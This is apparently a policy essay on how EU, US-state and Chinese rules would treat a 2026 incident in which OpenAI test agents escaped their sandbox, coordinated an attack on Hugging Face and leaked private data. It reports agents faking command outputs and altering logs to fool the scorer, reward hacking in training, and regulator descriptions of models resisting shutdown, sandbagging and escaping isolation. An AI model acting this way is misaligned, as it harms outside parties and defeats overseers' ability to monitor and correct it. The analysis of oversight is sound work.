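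Article 55 may not have applied to the main model at all, because OpenAI never released it, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The exclusion for models used in research before release fits a test of this kind better than it fits a model that does a company's everyday work. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and they copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI was offering that model in the EU, it arguably owed a report on only 5% of the attack. Regulators would probably not want to draw that line in an investigation, and the Commission would have good reason to treat the attack as one event.

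The wiki incident is even harder to classify. It does not fit the five-day or the 15-day category well, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable damage. OpenAI filed a report anyway, though neither side has explained under which duty. Companies have some reason to report doubtful cases, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

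### California: injury or deception

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act shortens the general deadline to 72 hours but did not yet apply in July. The two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, as one of four things:

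- somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

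The July attack does not meet the weights clause, because the public accounts describe neither stolen weights nor an injury. Its cause resembles what the catastrophic risk clause describes, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents had arguably escaped OpenAI's control, but the clause on loss of control also requires an injury. The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that can cover an event in which nobody was harmed.

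Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered for the policy institute LawAI in July whether the attack fell under the deception clause. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that agents had faked the recorded result of a command in more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and that others had tried to alter logs. The fakes were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; they were mostly trying to fool the scorer. A prosecutor could argue that the scorer and the logs were OpenAI's monitoring, and that the clause does not require that a human be deceived.

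KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets SB 53's exclusion for tests as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception, whereas ExploitGym elicits hacking against assigned targets. Under SB 53, companies also report whether each incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislators evidently expected some incidents to happen before release.

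Whether the clause applied depends mainly on the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited losses is far less severe than an event with mass casualties. But the clause can apply without large losses if the behaviour shows that the risk has materially increased. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company and gained administrator access to part of their developer's cloud systems, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". These facts are a fairly strong argument that the clause applied, though a court could still find the connection to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage too remote.

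California's officials disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings, so he could not have weighed the faked records. His conclusion may still be right, but the timing shows the difficulty with the clause, because the state needs details that it is supposed to get from a company's report to decide whether the company must report at all.

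### Should a warning be enough?

The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible up to a point, because companies deal with minor intrusions and odd test results all the time, and a small state office could not read a report on each. A company might also test its models less thoroughly if it had to report every embarrassing result to the government.

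Arnold and Llerena reply that officials will hear about a disaster anyway, so a duty to report only mass harm adds little. They would require reports of events the government can learn from, for example because they were unexpected, revealed advanced hacking or biological abilities, or exposed a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest a short notice first and details later, periodic reports for less urgent events, and confidentiality for trade secrets. They would keep the current narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. This seems the better design, since reports under SB 53 contain little more than a date and a brief description, and OpenAI could have described the June warnings that way with almost no effort.

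State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a much larger harm, even without an injury or deception. Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain, because a company could have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

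Even if SB 53 had applied, Californians would not necessarily have learned of the attack, because the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. But besides requiring companies to report incidents, SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public. That could help in cases like the German wiki, where outsiders noticed first.

### China's rules start with the agent

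Chinese regulators have concentrated less on defining an incident than on what an agent may do and how people can stop it. Framework 3.0 describes the danger in terms that match the July attack closely. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of conduct:

- models that received an order to shut down and kept working, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
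- models that recognised a test and performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done;
- models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems.

TC260 does not name any companies. A second box covers cyberattacks that agents carry out on their own initiative. The accompanying text says that an agent with a legitimate task may exceed its rules, form an intention to attack and act on it, with no malicious person involved. TC260 attributes these attacks to weak limits on model behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring.

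Under the Framework, an escape during a test therefore counts as a risk even if nobody is hurt, two points that are harder to settle under American law. But the Framework is a recommendation, so it does not require companies to report the escape.

TC260's list of agent risks also omits groups going out of control, which the classification treats as a separate danger only for robots and similar machines. The list covers misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory, all of which can affect an agent that works alone. Cooperation was central to the July attack, because agents passed on discoveries that others could not have made within their own test runs.

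The Framework's appendix on agents contains the practical controls. Like Singapore's guidance, it limits what each agent can access. In July both the message board and the route to the internet ran through a shared server that the agents needed only for installing software. An auditor strictly applying the principle of minimal permissions would probably have questioned that arrangement. Giving each agent a fixed identity would mostly have helped afterwards, when investigators had to work out which of 1,200 agents had done what.

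In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India, the policy says developers should improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by agents, intervene, block it and recover from it. It also says users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. The call for intervention applies most directly to the July attack, because OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents on 27 June and its staff let the test continue. The rule on users fits less well, because a test has no customer who could approve or refuse an action.

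Policy opinions of this kind generally carry no penalties. The planned mandatory standard for agent safety would have more force. Beijing has made companies wait for regulation before, as in 2023, when Chinese developers delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But the standard might not cover internal tests, and it would do little to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent without the required controls.

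There is no good record yet by which to judge China's approach. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it. China's general rules on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of affected networks only hours to notify the authorities. If agents attacked a Chinese platform, its operator would have to report quickly, but the agents' developer might not have to report at all.

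### What could have stopped the attack in June

The length of a reporting deadline matters less than the event that triggers it. The table shows when each report would have been due if the same incident had been reportable under all three rules, including New York's, which was not yet in force.

| Rule | Due if the clock started with the alert of 27 June | Due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
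| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU Code, 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the reporting deadline had been counted from 20 July, every report would have arrived after Hugging Face had told the public. Counting from the earlier date would have given officials in New York and Brussels at least nine days' warning. If the EU Code applied to an unreleased model, the agents' unauthorised control of OpenAI's own server was arguably already a serious cybersecurity breach in June. A company would have had more trouble finding a reason to report under the American definition.

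Early notice might not have prevented much, because the AI Office could not order corrections until 2 August and officials would have needed to understand within days what OpenAI's own staff had not. A duty to report would probably have helped most inside the company, where it would have given someone senior a reason to connect what one team saw in May with the alert in June. The leaders who handled the outage in July might then have known about the message board.

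Rules on agents could have worked earlier, because the first warning signs were breaches of access limits more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's response supports this view, since the company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. But OpenAI already had weaker forms of isolation and monitoring, and the September escape that led it to hold back training came after it had promised improvements. A law that requires controls a company believes it already has will change little unless somebody checks whether they work.

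Controls on access also do not remove the cause. OpenAI found that in a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. The EU Code comes closest to covering this stage because it includes a duty to assess loss of control during development, but incident rules would never reveal what happens there.

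China's approach would probably have caught the attack first if it had been binding and had covered internal tests, but it currently does not meet either condition. This assessment relies on OpenAI's timeline, since no Chinese regulator has yet enforced such a rule on a frontier developer. The decisive moment was on 27 June, when on-call staff had traced the alert to agents and had to choose whether to stop the test. No rule in force in Europe, America or China clearly required them to stop it.

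## Who checks the developers and what a breach costs

A government can check for itself whether a developer's safety controls work or rely on someone else to do so. Six kinds of outside check on frontier developers exist or will start by 2028. Only the European Commission and the CAC can issue their own orders after a check.

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | Access | Models before release? | Orders |
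|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (binding) | The Commission | Up to weights and source code | Possible, but release does not wait for it | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal, recall |
| Illinois auditor (binding from 2028) | The developer | Unredacted documents | Not necessarily, since the audit is yearly | None |
| California's recognised verifiers (voluntary) | The developer | Whatever the two agree | If the developer wants | None |
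| White House Accord's auditor (voluntary) | The developer | Whatever the two agree | Possible, since the promise covers training | None |
| Evaluators inside companies (voluntary) | The developer chooses; METR took no payment from Anthropic | Close to an employee's in principle | Yes, within limits the company sets | None |
| CAC (binding for public services) | The company assesses itself, then officials check | The service, with explanations of data and algorithms | Yes, if the public will use the service | Corrections, suspension |

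### From a conversation to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its first choice is a "technical compliance dialogue" about how a company assesses and reduces risks. If that is not enough, the Commission has four formal steps, which it can take in a different order if it needs to:

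1. It can demand documents and other information under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.
2. It can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* in the same European Commission edition. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and it needs a reason, such as inadequate documents or a systemic risk to investigate.
3. It can ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
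4. It can open proceedings for a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

The articles use the word "request", but a developer can be fined for not complying. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a requested measure.

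The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of testing. Testers can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to change the system's state while they work, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did, so the company can't study the questions and prepare for the next visit.

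Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so alarming documents alone are not enough. It can restrict or withdraw a model without meeting that condition, though it would have to defend so severe a step in court. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to the market, so none of them would stop a training run or keep the company's own researchers from using the model.

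In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it has prima facie evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Since the full report on a model's risks may arrive only on release day or later, the AI Office would have to ask early and move fast to test a model before release.

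The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either through an open call or directly from its scientific panel, a group of outside specialists. A simple majority of the panel can also start the process by sending an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, self-improvement and how well people can still monitor new models. No alert has become public.

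### Checkers whom the developer hires

According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois requires developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, much as a listed company hires accountants. Accountants do find problems, because they have a reputation to protect, but a firm that hopes to be rehired also has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois legislature tried to limit this risk with rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises.

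These rules don't solve the problem of timing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor who came once a year would spend much of the visit on models the company had already replaced. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency agency summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Officials could compare these summaries with the audits to spot discrepancies.

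Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a move from disclosure towards verification. The EU's Code of Practice falls between the two, because signatories choose their own outside evaluators. The European Commission has invited specialists to help it work out how independent and qualified the evaluators must be.

California is working on the quality of auditors but does not yet require developers to use them, so a developer would hire a recognised verifier mainly to have a good audit to show in a lawsuit.

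Under the White House Accord, the company decides even what qualifications its auditor needs. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) fairly describes the Accord as "self-regulatory".

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more than any of these auditors, because they can talk to staff and follow the work as it happens. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how much such evaluators can learn and how much control the company keeps over the arrangement. Evaluators on these terms who concluded that a model was too dangerous to use could do no more than warn the company and then leave.

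### China's check before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence, though only for services that the public will use. The developer tests its own service or pays another organisation to do so, then files the results with the local office of the CAC. Under the assessment standard, the service must acceptably answer at least 90% of 1,000 or more questions drawn at random from a test bank, and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it is supposed to decline. Officials can also question the model themselves and, under the 2023 measures, make the company explain its training data and algorithms. A company that fails must fix the service before launching it.

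Unlike any European or American regulator, the CAC routinely examines models before their public release. It mostly looks for forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable answers, so a service could pass with high marks even if its model would break out of a test environment when given tools. Spot checks after launch have the same limit.

### A fine in minutes of revenue

Suppose a developer had revenue of $50 billion last year, or about $95,000 a minute. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the most it could pay for a breach of the AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here the percentage applies:

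0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

| Law | Largest fine | Share of $50 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Reportedly $3 million per violation | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
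| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 0.003% | 15 minutes |
| White House Accord | None | 0 | None |

The $3 million figure for Illinois comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, which told readers to check it against the bill. Latham & Watkins mention a different amount for later violations, so the $3 million probably applies only to repeat violations, as in New York. The three states otherwise enforce their laws in nearly the same way, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

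The state amounts are per violation, but California's attorney general would need 1,500 violations at the maximum to match the European fine. The fine gives a company of this size little reason to obey SB 53, and the bad publicity and the lawsuit are better reasons. The European fine is a real cost, but it is smaller relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it on the previous financial year. If the developer's revenue had risen from $20 billion the year before to $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

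Losing the EU market would cost the developer more than any of these fines. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, a withdrawal would cost it $10 billion in revenue a year. The developer would know that the Commission would hesitate to order the withdrawal of a model that European businesses depend on.

Fines under older laws can also be larger than those under the new ones. A first breach of the FTC's ban on deception usually carries no fine, but the company often has to accept an order, and breaking that order carries a fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating an earlier privacy order. China's privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of turnover, and the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022, partly under that law. Our developer would risk a fine of up to $2.5 billion for misusing personal data in China, but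 no fine for ignoring the Framework's advice on loss of control.

### The record to December 2026

By early December, European regulators had asked AI companies many questions but had not fined any of them. Mondaq dates the first information requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked, among other things, how companies would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model, and what they did with outside evaluators' advice.

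OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

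Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No evaluation, restriction or fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models had become public.

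A case would be hard to win because, Constantin reports, lawyers think the research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest another route: treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could also argue that the July attack took place about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission has time to respond, since it can fine a developer up to five years after the conduct. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

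American authorities have relied on consumer law. The FTC had confirmed its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of September without alleging any violation, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later it sent both companies civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the agency also wants marketing material and plans to question senior executives. No complaint or settlement was publicly known by early December.

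Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October, alleging violations of consumer protection laws. No case under SB 53 became public in the law's first eleven months. New York and Illinois could not have brought cases under their own frontier AI laws, which were not yet in force.

No public report describes an investigation or penalty in China over loss of control, dangerous capabilities or self-improvement. China has no binding rule on frontier dangers, so officials have no breach to punish. The CAC does enforce other AI rules, and in a campaign in the spring of 2025 it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as failing to register or to label content.

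### Powers without inspectors, or inspectors without powers

The Commission's critics doubt that it has enough staff to use its powers. Before August the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, Virkkunen told the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A study as large as METR's at Anthropic takes about two and a half full-time people. Running one at each of ten developers at once would take 25 people, more than half of the safety unit, which also has to read model and incident reports. Studies of this size seem possible at a few companies but not as a routine.

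Supporters of voluntary access argue that a law would mostly add paperwork, and they can point to results. The most useful public accounts of what happened in 2026 came from evaluators with no legal powers. METR and Redwood reported on the Hugging Face attack, and METR reported on Anthropic's research. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release without a statute. Companies can show such evaluators things they would keep from a regulator, since the evaluators can't fine them, and skilled testers may prefer to work where they can see the newest models.

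However, the companies decided what their voluntary accounts covered. OpenAI's terms excluded the warnings of May and June, whose records the Commission could demand if the Act applies to the test. Voluntary access also depends on a company's goodwill, even when the company is least willing to cooperate. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic initially volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office, though both developers say they want more oversight.

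The European Commission can, however, hire the skills it lacks. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and put out a tender for technical help that includes the evaluation of agents. It could appoint a group such as METR to test a model on its behalf, and the company could not refuse access. The Commission's own independence rules complicate this, because it must take into account an expert's contracts with the developer, "or any other provider", over at least the previous twelve months. The evaluators who know the leading laboratories best gained that knowledge through agreements with them. The rule does not automatically exclude these evaluators, but a developer could use the agreements to object to their appointment.

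A strict reading of the independence requirement would leave the Commission with experts who had never seen inside a frontier laboratory, while a loose one would let a developer's recent partners judge that developer. I think the loose reading, with full disclosure of past agreements, would do less harm, at least until more qualified people are available. Regulators can recruit or borrow expertise within months, but evaluators without legal authority have no comparable way to gain the power to demand records.
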